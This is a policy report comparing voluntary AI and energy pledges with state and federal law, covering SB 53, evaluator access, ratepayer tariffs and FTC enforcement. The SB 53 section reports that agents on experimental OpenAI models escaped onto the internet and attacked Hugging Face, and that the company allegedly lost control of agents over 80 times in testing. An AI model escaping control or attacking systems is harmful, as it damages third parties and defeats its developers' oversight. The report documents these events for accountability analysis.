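The study also has no baseline. Adobe got a point for forming a coalition on labeling digital content, but it launched the coalition in 2019, four years before it signed a White House pledge, so the pledge can't have been the reason. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after signing a pledge, what they have done about each commitment and what they changed because of it. Anthropic has a web page that lists what it has done about each of its promises. This makes checking easier, though readers can't tell from the page which actions the company would have taken anyway.

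### Earlier and later checks

Journalists looked at the 2023 commitments before the researchers did. For the first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders and reporting to the public.

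The two checks mostly agree when they cover the same companies. Heikkilä asked only the original seven, which averaged 57% on red-teaming, while the nine that signed later averaged 19%. This is why the praise for red-teaming seems to conflict with the 35% in the table, which is the average for all 16 companies.

The site Transformer also published a check in July 2024. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the site that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often did so weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

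Stein-Perlman also complained that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Five months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bounties. OpenAI may have improved the program in between, or the researchers may have interpreted the promise more generously. The wording allows harsh and generous readings, and Stein-Perlman acknowledged that even a bounty with many exclusions "arguably complies".

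Nobody appears to have repeated the full study since. Other scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grade companies against standards the graders chose rather than against the companies' promises. The best data on the 2023 commitments therefore stop at the end of 2024. They don't cover the far more capable models the signatories have built since, and they leave out xAI, which signed the Accord but not the earlier pledge.

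### Outside evaluators since the Accord

The Accord is only two months old and sets no deadlines, so no signatory has clearly broken it yet. Two of the six have given outside evaluators more access since they signed.

Anthropic was the first company to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), about two weeks after the signing, that six METR employees had received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

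OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, Transluce builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. All four have an agreed scope and publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

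These arrangements go beyond the Accord by letting evaluators tell the public what they find, whereas the Accord sends an auditor's findings to a committee of the company's board. The evaluators' reports could therefore supply some of the evidence that Wang and colleagues lacked about a company's conduct from a source other than the company itself.

It is less clear that these arrangements are the audits the companies promised. The Accord calls for an outside body to judge whether a company's controls work as intended. An evaluator with a narrow scope might, for example, study one model's tendency to deceive people without examining the company's controls as a whole. Neither company appears to have named any of these organizations as its auditor under the Accord, or to have described the arrangements as a way to carry it out.

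The Accord may not have prompted them either. Senator Schiff praised the idea of monitors inside AI companies in mid-September, before Zuckerberg proposed a pledge, and a step this large is hard to arrange from scratch in two weeks. Signing may have encouraged Anthropic and OpenAI to move faster or go further, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison describes their access fairly, but a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation. METR's work with both companies also matters, because few organizations have the skills for this job and any of them would find it hard to lose access to a leading developer.

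Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have announced anything similar since the signing. The Accord doesn't require them to disclose whether they are looking for auditors, have already hired some, or are doing nothing.

### The first year of California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so it has been in force for eleven months. Besides requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, the law protects employees who report dangers, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* predicted that the law's value would depend on how the state carried it out and whether it kept the definition of a frontier model up to date.

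Large developers post their safety frameworks on their own websites. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before the deadline. There is no official scorecard of which companies have complied or how good their frameworks are. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) listed basic questions California had yet to settle, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

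Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The office must publish anonymized totals every year, starting in 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, if any.

The best-known incident of the year seems to have fallen outside SB 53. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply and that Scott Wiener, its author, regards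 this as a mistake.

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Since SB 53 generally requires a report only when someone is hurt, a company could lose control of its agents dozens of times, report nothing and still obey the law. A low number of reported incidents in the state's first summary would therefore not be very reassuring.

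After the attack, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 when it released its latest models. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation.

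Still, the complaint shows how the law is supposed to work. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so an outsider can compare a company's framework with its model reports and point to a missing document as a possible violation. Under the voluntary 2023 commitments, a similar gap would only have lowered OpenAI's score in an outside study.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he sent OpenAI a subpoena (a legal demand for information) in late September and was also monitoring whether the wider industry obeyed California's laws. In *Rob Bonta*, Cheng (2026) quoted him as saying he was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

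Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint's front page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53, the state's AI safety law. The state may have chosen the older laws because they cover more kinds of conduct, which would fit the gap Wiener complained about. The biggest case against an AI developer in California so far is therefore little help in judging whether companies obey SB 53.

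California's suit against OpenAI bears on whether the company kept its word in general. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. If this is true, the company that scored highest for disclosure in 2024 was making misleading disclosures by 2026. The allegations have not been tested in court, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) included no response from the company.

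The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators full details of the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and heavily edited messages. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in the same month. A company can be open with evaluators it has chosen, on terms it has agreed to, and much less open with a state that might fine it. The threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to hide things, which is a real drawback of legal enforcement. But an official investigation revealed the figure of 80 losses of control, which no voluntary report seems to have contained.

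### Whether the two records can be compared

Comparing the 52% average with the handful of alleged violations in California doesn't show that companies obey laws better than they keep pledges. Wang and colleagues checked 480 promises one by one and gave zero whenever they found no evidence that a promise had been kept. Nobody has searched for breaches of SB 53 as systematically, and the incident reports are secret. A similar study of SB 53 might find many more failures, or very few.

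The 2023 commitments and SB 53 also differ in which companies they cover and what those companies must do. The average for the 2023 commitments includes firms such as Adobe and Palantir, which SB 53 may not cover. Those commitments included broad goals like helping with society's greatest challenges, while most of the law's duties involve publishing or reporting specific information. Companies would probably comply better with the law's duties even if neither set were enforceable. Several large developers had also written safety frameworks under the Seoul pledge before California required them, so that pledge deserves some of the credit for their compliance.

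Public reports on new models offer a fairer comparison, because companies pledged to publish them and the law requires them to. A researcher could apply the seven public-reporting indicators to models released in 2025, before the law took effect, and to models released in 2026, using developers below California's threshold as the baseline. If the average score of covered companies rose from 70% to 90% while that of the others rose from 50% to 60%, covered companies would have gained 10 points more, and the law might account for that difference.

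The best comparison group would be developers whose models fall between the European and Californian thresholds. They face the EU's safety rules but not California's, so the EU's rules would be less likely to distort the result. The researcher would also have to act fairly soon, because once similar laws in New York and Illinois, covered in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), are in force, it will be harder to tell which state's law changed a company's behavior. Even a careful study would have a small sample because few companies train models of this size, so one company's decision to stop publishing its safety tests could change the result.

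## The energy pledge compared with state electricity law

Since March 2026, AI companies have faced both a White House pledge and state laws on the cost of powering data centers, the buildings that house the computers they use to train and run their models. Electricity is in some ways a better subject than model safety for comparing pledges with statutes, because the pledge and the laws deal with much the same costs, and outsiders can measure those costs in dollars.

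### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Most American households get their electricity through a utility with a monopoly on delivery in their area, and in most cases a state commission approves its prices. When the utility builds a power line, the commission usually lets it recover the cost from customers over several decades, plus a profit. If a data center needs a bigger line and the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for part of an upgrade they did not need.

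A data center can also raise the price of other people's power. In some regions, electricity suppliers pay power plants to be available when demand is highest, and an auction sets the price of this "capacity". Suppose existing customers need 10,000 megawatts of it at $100 per megawatt per day. Then a data center that needs 500 megawatts opens before any new power plant does, and the price rises to $120. The data center pays $21.9 million a year for its own capacity, but the existing customers together pay $73 million a year more than before. So a company can pay for all the capacity it uses and still raise other customers' costs.

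PJM operates the grid for 67 million people from Virginia to Illinois. Its benchmark capacity price rose 833% between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years, partly because of forecasts of data center demand, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The price rose another 22% the following year. PJM cannot charge the increase only to data centers, because under its rules all customers in a zone pay the same capacity price.

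The utility may also build for demand that never arrives or soon disappears, leaving its remaining customers to pay for plants and lines that nobody needs. This happened in much of the country in the 1980s, when forecasts of fast growth proved wrong, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer Protection Reality Part 1*.

A data center can also lower bills. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so if the grid has room for a new customer, that customer's payments leave less for everyone else to cover. The study behind Power Magazine's figures, which the utilities' trade group commissioned, found that average household rates had roughly kept pace with inflation over five years. It attributed the largest increases in California to wildfire spending. In Maryland and Pennsylvania, where most utilities own no power plants and pass capacity costs directly to customers, household rates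 rose by about 18% in the year to October 2025. Rates changed little for customers of Dominion Energy, which owns plants, although the capacity price in its zone rose almost as much as the benchmark.

### The pledge, clause by clause

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five clauses. One is about local jobs and training, and the others are about electricity.

Under the pledge, companies will "build, bring, or buy" the generation needed for their new demand from "new or otherwise additive power plants" and pay its full cost. The pledge does not define "additive". Google's plan to help restart Duane Arnold, a closed nuclear plant in Iowa, would surely count. Amazon's deal to buy power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is harder to classify because the plant was already running, though Amazon could argue that its money helps keep the plant open. In Michigan,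 Oracle and a developer are building a campus for OpenAI that will draw on the local utility's existing plants, with new batteries that the project pays for. Batteries help when demand is high, but they do not generate power.

The clause also has no dates. TechInformed reported that gas turbine manufacturers have backlogs through 2030. If a data center opens in 2027 and its power plant opens in 2031, other customers compete with it for power for four years, and this does not breach the pledge. Anthropic, which was not among the seven signatories in March, had made a more careful promise in February to cover any price increases that its demand caused before new supply came online.

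Under the pledge, companies will pay for all the new delivery upgrades "required to service their data centers", including "adequate" network upgrade costs. This is much easier to apply to a cable that runs to one building than to a regional line that serves three data centers, a factory and a growing suburb. An engineer could say that the data centers made the regional line necessary, or that the region would have needed it by 2035 anyway, and the companies' bills would be very different depending on the answer.

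Under the pledge, companies will "voluntarily negotiate" separate rate structures with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the power. This is probably the most valuable promise for households, because it addresses the risk that they will have to pay for unused plants. But the pledge sets no minimum contract length, so a company could say it had kept its word after negotiating a five-year deal for a power line with a 40-year life.

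The companies pledge to make their backup generators available "whenever possible" when power is scarce. That qualifier is partly justified, because many of these generators burn diesel and air permits limit how many hours they can run. But it also lets each company decide whether to supply power when it is needed most.

The pledge doesn't list the sites it covers, and it is unclear how it applies when a signatory rents space in another company's data center. Anthropic admitted the same gap in its own promise and said it was still working out how to deal with the effects of its leased capacity. The White House also didn't name anyone to check compliance. Power Magazine noted that the White House had announced no independent audits, no penalties and no method for deciding whether a company had paid enough.

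Trump's proclamation of the same day, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), is much more ambitious. In it, the companies "guarantee" that their data centers' energy needs won't increase household electricity costs. This commits them to a result, whereas the five clauses only commit them to actions. In the capacity example above, the company could arguably keep all five clauses and still raise household electricity costs.

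### Promises that depend on somebody else

A technology company can't set its own electricity rate. State commissions decide retail rates. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission but has no authority over sales to households. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, therefore argued that the pledge "does nothing to help consumers", according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

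Peskoe is right about who decides, but "nothing" seems too strong. Companies take part in rate cases, and they often have better lawyers than the households on the other side. If a company has publicly promised to pay for every upgrade, a consumer advocate can quote the promise when the company asks a commission for a discount. The pledge could then help consumers, but only if the commission is willing to act on it.

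State law can also prevent a company from keeping its pledge. In many states a business must buy its power from the local monopoly utility, so it can't contract directly with the owner of a new plant. The R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump’s AI ratepayer protection* argues that states should let business customers choose their supplier, which would make it easier to "build, bring, or buy" power. R Street favors free markets and would presumably want this reform even without the pledge.

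On July 23, 2026, Trump tried to bring in some of the people who do decide by extending the pledge to utilities, developers and states. The EPA (2026), the environmental agency that hosted the event, called them "the full chain of parties" behind a family's bill. The signers included 23 governors and at least 187 companies, among them the utilities Duke Energy and Southern Company and the data center developers Equinix and Digital Realty, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. By September the total had passed 300.

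The expansion partly fixed the problem with rented data centers, because some of the landlords have now signed too. Utilities can also propose new rates to their commissions, which technology companies generally cannot. The governors who signed have limited control over rates. They appoint the commissioners in most states, but a commission has to decide each case on the law and the evidence.

Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that all 23 governors were Republicans and that Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. The governor of Virginia is therefore not among the 23, although Virginia was the only state where data centers used more than a fifth of the electricity. The White House says the pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. This is presumably the share that the signatories deliver,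 and a utility can be counted in it without having changed any of its rates.

### What states require

States regulate these costs through statutes and tariffs. A tariff here is a utility's official list of prices and terms for a class of customers. A commission approves it under powers given by statute, and the utility and its customers must then follow it. The table compares the pledge with two statutes and one tariff, all from 2025. AEP Ohio is the utility that serves Columbus, where many technology companies have built data centers.

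| Measure | Who is covered | Minimum payment | Length of contract | Leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Signatories, with no size threshold | Agreed rates, "whether they use the electricity or not" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Texas SB 6 | New customers of 75 megawatts or more | None in the statute | None in the statute | No exit fee in the statute, but customers must show a financial commitment before they connect |
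| Oregon's POWER Act | Data centers and similar users above 20 megawatts | Required, but the statute does not set the amount | At least 10 years | No fixed exit fee in the statute |
| AEP Ohio's tariff | New data centers above 25 megawatts | 85% of the capacity the customer signed up for | Up to 12 years, including up to four years to build up demand | Exit fee, backed by proof that the customer can pay |

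In **Texas**, SB 6 mainly addresses reliability and the problem of developers reserving power they may never use. Customers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. In an emergency, the grid operator can order large customers to run their backup generators or reduce their use. The last clause of the pledge covers the same subject, but with the qualifier "whenever possible". SB 6 is less definite about who pays for the wider grid. It required the state commission to review how it divides transmission costs, but did not set the shares.

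**Oregon** went further on costs by requiring its utility commission to put data centers in a separate customer class, so that other customers do not pay for them. But the law applies only to investor-owned utilities. Google's data centers in The Dalles buy power from a public utility district, and Amazon's in eastern Oregon buy from a cooperative. A pledge can cover these kinds of suppliers without a new law, and the American Public Power Association signed Trump's pledge in July.

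AEP Ohio's tariff has the clearest numbers, and some evidence suggests that it changed what developers did. After the commission approved it in July 2025, requests from data centers fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Many of the dropped projects were probably speculative, but removing them is still useful because the utility might otherwise build lines for them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had opposed the tariff and backed a rival proposal. Because AEP Ohio only delivers power, the tariff's minimum payment doesn't address PJM's capacity prices.

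Terms like these were spreading well before the pledge. Power Magazine cites a database that listed 66 tariffs and service rules for large customers across 34 states in November 2025. Regulators had already approved 36 of the 66. In May 2026, Florida's governor signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. Oklahoma passed its Data Center Consumer Ratepayer Protection Act the same month, according to OK Energy Today's *Colorado fails in data center bill* (2026).

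Bills failed in other states, including Colorado, where the sponsor promised to bring the bill back the following year. The Kentucky House passed ratepayer protections by 90 votes to 8, but they stalled in the Senate, according to WVXU (2026), a public radio station. Supporters added them to another bill, and the legislature dropped them at the end of the session.

### When the data center leaves

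Contract terms matter most when a customer leaves early. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on a grid upgrade for one data center and plans to recover the money over 20 years through equal payments of $30 million a year, ignoring interest. If the data center closes after year 8, it will have paid $240 million, leaving $360 million unpaid.

A contract on terms like AEP Ohio's would recover some of this. If the data center had signed for 12 years with an 85% minimum payment, it would owe $25.5 million for each of the four years left, or $102 million in total. Other customers would cover the remaining $258 million for the unused upgrade. If there are a million of them and they pay it off over the 12 years left in the original plan, each would pay $21.50 a year.

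An exit fee might help a lot or make things worse, depending on how the contract defines it:

| Terms | Data center pays after leaving | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | $0 | $360 million |
| 12-year contract with an 85% minimum | $102 million | $258 million |
| The same contract, but the customer can leave early for a fee of three years' minimum payments | $76.5 million | $283.5 million |
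| The same contract, plus an exit fee of $100 million | $202 million | $158 million |
| Exit fee equal to the whole unpaid cost | $360 million | $0 |

In the third row, the fee replaces the four years of payments the customer still owed, so the customer pays less by leaving. Consumer advocates therefore need to check whether a fee adds to the minimum payments or replaces them.

The length of the contract matters more than the percentage. Raising the minimum from 85% to 100% would bring in $18 million more after the data center left. Keeping the minimum at 85% but extending the contract to 20 years would bring in $204 million more and leave other customers to pay $54 million. Contracts shorter than the life of the equipment are common. In Louisiana, for instance, Meta's contract with the utility Entergy runs for 15 years, while the gas plants Entergy is building to serve Meta's data center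 could run for 30 years or more.

These sums depend on the customer being able to pay. A developer may set up a separate company for each site, and if that company goes bankrupt, the utility can collect little beyond the collateral it already holds. Google says its model contract for large customers includes upfront collateral and guaranteed minimum payments. Another solution is to make the customer pay the $600 million before construction starts, though few companies besides the largest could afford to.

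Another data center might also take over the site. If one arrived after two years and paid the full $30 million a year for the remaining ten, other customers would have to cover only $60 million, even with no contract. Two days after the companies signed the pledge, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, and that Meta was in talks to lease the space. But a utility can't count on this, because if demand for AI computing fell sharply, many data centers would close at about the same time and few companies would be looking for an empty one.

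Taken literally, the pledge is tougher than AEP Ohio's tariff. A signatory promised to pay for "all" the delivery upgrades its data centers require, which in this example means the whole $360 million. The tariff's minimum payments would bring in less than a third of that. But under the tariff, AEP Ohio could bill the customer for its share and sue if it did not pay.

### The record since March 2026

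The White House says the pledge is already working. In July, its *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) listed benefits in seven states, including roughly $2 billion for customers in Mississippi from Entergy's agreement with Amazon, and at least $1.4 billion over 15 years in Indiana from a utility's arrangements with Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

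At least some of this would have happened without the pledge. Power Magazine had already reported in March that Indiana's regulators had approved the Amazon agreement, with projected savings of about $1 billion over 15 years. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, praised savings from the company's existing Louisiana project at the March signing. These savings are also forecasts that depend on assumptions about what bills would have been without the data center. For some sites, the White House's claims are more limited than they seem. It says Meta will pay all the costs "to connect" its Louisiana data center, which is a narrower promise than paying for the plants that supply it.

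Many of the utilities that signed in July said the pledge described what they already did. In the White House's *What They Are Saying*, Indiana Michigan Power said it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking". Vincent Sorgi, head of the utility PPL, pointed to the company's "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs". If the tariffs protect customers, a pledge to have them probably adds little.

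Household bills can't yet settle the question. Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said in July that they had risen 18% since January 2025, though she did not attribute all of the increase to data centers (Castor, 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). Most of that period came before the pledge, and new contracts take years to affect what a household pays. The consulting firm ICF expects rising demand to push monthly bills up by 15% to 40% by 2030. Trump predicted that bills would "actually come down" because data centers would have spare power to sell from their own plants. Energy market experts disagreed, according to *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026).

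When prices in PJM's region stayed high, the White House blamed PJM. A spokeswoman said in July that the operator had failed to implement principles that the administration and all 13 of the region's governors had signed in January. The signatories wanted data centers to pay more of the cost of new power plants, among other things. The White House's complaint is partly fair, since no technology company can rewrite PJM's rules. But the principles, like the pledge, were non-binding, so PJM did not have to follow them.

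The companies' conduct has been mixed. Microsoft supports a proposed Wisconsin tariff that would charge very large customers the full cost of serving them, and it announced its support before the pledge. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said the company had accepted minimum charges and financial guarantees in several states. At the signing, Gwynne Shotwell of SpaceX promised that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main supply for its supercomputer, a commitment specific enough for outsiders to check. In California, however, the industry has opposed bills to protect households from price increases caused by data centers. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, called it "disappointing, but perhaps not surprising" that companies signed the pledge while fighting state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises".

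It is hard to see why a company that intends to pay all its costs would object in principle to a law that requires it to. The company might still have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, such as a badly drawn threshold or a duty that applies to data centers but exempts a steel mill that uses as much power.

The pledge also had a political purpose. Trump said at the signing that technology companies "need some PR help", according to MeriTalk. In a February poll of Wisconsin voters, 70% said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, up from 55% about six months earlier. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, which cites the poll, calls the pledge an important step but one unlikely to reduce the opposition.

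### The attempt to write the pledge into federal law

In June 2026, Castor and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have put parts of the pledge into law. Google and Microsoft backed it, according to *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026). The original version covered any project that needed 100 megawatts or more. In July, the House energy committee narrowed it to data centers and passed it 52 to 0. The data center industry objected to the late changes. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) made the same objection in September, after the full House had passed the bill 417 to 3.

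The bill required less than its title suggested. Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, said it would require financial assurances up front, in case demand changed after a utility had built for it. But states would not have had to adopt any standard. They would only have had to start considering one within a year and finish within two, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). A commission could have held hearings, rejected the standard and still complied.

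Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked quick passage on September 17 for this reason. He wanted "real legislation, with real teeth" instead of "voluntary pledges or suggestions to states", and offered his own bill to make large users finance the grid infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, blocked Heinrich's bill. On September 30, the day after the companies signed the Accord, the House bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, with 57 in favor and 43 against, CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reported.

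Only four Democrats voted for the bill. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois agreed that data centers should pay for grid upgrades but said the bill did "nothing to establish this requirement" (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center*). John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, accused Democrats of blocking relief for families. The election was five weeks away, and several of the bill's sponsors were in close races.

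Congress still considered a law after the pledge, and the pledge supplied some of its content. But the pledge may also have helped lower expectations for the law, because Republicans could describe a bill that asked states to think about the problem as carrying out the president's promise. Households probably lost little when the bill failed. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners had expected it to "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

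## What happens to a company that breaks its word

If a technology company signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and then let a utility charge households for its new power line, those households could complain to the state commission. But neither they nor the White House could sue the company for breaking the pledge. The same is true of the 2023 commitments and the Accord. Anyone who wants to enforce one of these promises has to show that the company also broke a law, usually one against misleading people.

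### Misleading the public

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (1983) set out in a policy statement what it must find before it calls something deceptive:

1. A company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people. The FTC doesn't have to find an actual victim.
2. A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances could take it in the misleading way.
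3. It was "material", meaning that it was likely to affect what people chose to buy or use.

AI pledges probably meet the third element, materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, and it treats claims about safety as material. A company could still argue that signing a White House pledge doesn't affect which chatbot people choose.

The first element is harder to prove. The FTC generally doesn't pursue honest opinions or obvious exaggeration. Most of the Accord is only advice about what companies "should" do, and a company that ignores its own advice hasn't necessarily said anything false. The signatories' closing promise is a better basis for a case, but the FTC would have to show that a company never meant to hire an auditor, or that consumers could reasonably have expected it to have hired one by now. The second would be difficult to show because the Accord has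 no deadline.

The invented statements below show how much the wording matters.

| What a company publishes | When it would be false | Strength of a deception case |
|---|---|---|
| "Developers should use an independent auditor" | Probably never | Very weak |
| "We are committed to using an independent auditor" | If the company had no such plan, or quietly dropped it | Possible, but the FTC would need internal documents |
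| "An independent auditor checked our controls last month" | If no auditor did | Strong |

The 2023 commitments are a little easier to enforce than the Accord, because the companies made specific promises, such as publishing a report on each significant new model. But the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over any White House AI pledge.

A company that loses an FTC deception case may not have to pay much at first. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. In 2021, the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money in court. But breaking an order can be expensive. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous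 year's revenue, for breaking the resulting order.

### Privacy Shield

The best model for an enforceable pledge is Privacy Shield, a 2016–2020 scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. European law restricts sending such data to countries with weaker privacy rules, but the US government and the European Commission agreed that American companies could receive it if they followed a set of privacy principles.

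Joining was voluntary, but each member certified to the Commerce Department every year that it followed the principles, and said so in its privacy policy. The department published a list of members. If a member ignored the principles, its privacy policy was false, and the FTC could act under Section 5 without a new statute.

More than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield by July 2020, when the EU's highest court struck it down. The court objected to US government surveillance, not to the companies' conduct. The FTC brought dozens of cases under Privacy Shield and an earlier scheme called Safe Harbor. Most were against companies that claimed to be members but had let their certification lapse or had never completed it. The FTC could prove this by comparing a company's website with the Commerce Department's list of members. It brought far fewer cases about whether members followed the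 scheme's principles, which would have required investigating how they handled data. Privacy Shield is therefore good evidence that the FTC can police claims of membership, but weaker evidence that it would judge the quality of an AI audit.

The White House could copy much of this design without a vote in Congress. It could ask each signatory of the Accord to state on its website, once a year, who audited its controls and when, and the Commerce Department could publish the answers. But companies joined Privacy Shield because they needed European data, and the Accord offers nothing comparable, so fewer companies might sign if the terms were tougher.

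### Investors and government buyers

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important, if it did so knowingly or recklessly and they lost money as a result. Vague promises rarely support such a case. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of a health insurer because the insurer's statements about following the rules were too generic for investors to rely on.

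More specific statements are riskier. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and cited its accident rates. After an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued. The judge let the case go ahead, and the company settled for $265 million. An AI company might face a similar claim if it told investors that outside auditors had approved its controls, and its share price then collapsed because those controls failed.

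Anthropic now has public shareholders who could bring such a case. Its prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, as Duball noted. Such warnings give a company some protection, because investors can't easily claim that it hid a risk it had disclosed. Securities law compensates investors for their losses but does nothing for people harmed by a model.

Government contracts could give a safety promise more force. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a contract of that size required a yearly outside audit and the company lied about the audits when billing the government, it could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, plus a penalty for each false claim. The damages could reach $600 million if the government had paid the full $200 million and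 got nothing of value.

The False Claims Act also gives employees a reason to come forward, because they can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. In 2022, the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misled agencies about its cybersecurity, and he received $2.61 million of it.

The Accord doesn't tie its promises to contracts. A president could do so, as Jimmy Carter did with voluntary wage and price standards.

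### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

Federal and state officials have pursued AI companies in 2026, but apparently not for breaking a White House pledge. The day after the companies signed the Accord, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on an FTC investigation. The agency had opened it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so a breach of the Accord cannot have been the reason.

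On October 14, the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency wanted marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and that it planned to make executives testify. Curi's account does not mention a pledge. The request for marketing materials would fit a deception case, in which the FTC would compare what the companies told customers with what the companies knew. The agency could use a signed pledge in the same way. It may close the investigation without suing anyone.

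Most states have their own versions of Section 5, and many let the attorney general seek fines for a first violation. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring people that ChatGPT was safe and quotes the company's claim that the product "helps keep teens safe by default".

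In its complaint, Florida also alleges that OpenAI broke promises about its own conduct. The company said it would give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control advanced AI, but the team allegedly got 1% to 2%. The state also alleges that the rushed testing of GPT-4o fell short of OpenAI's own safety framework.

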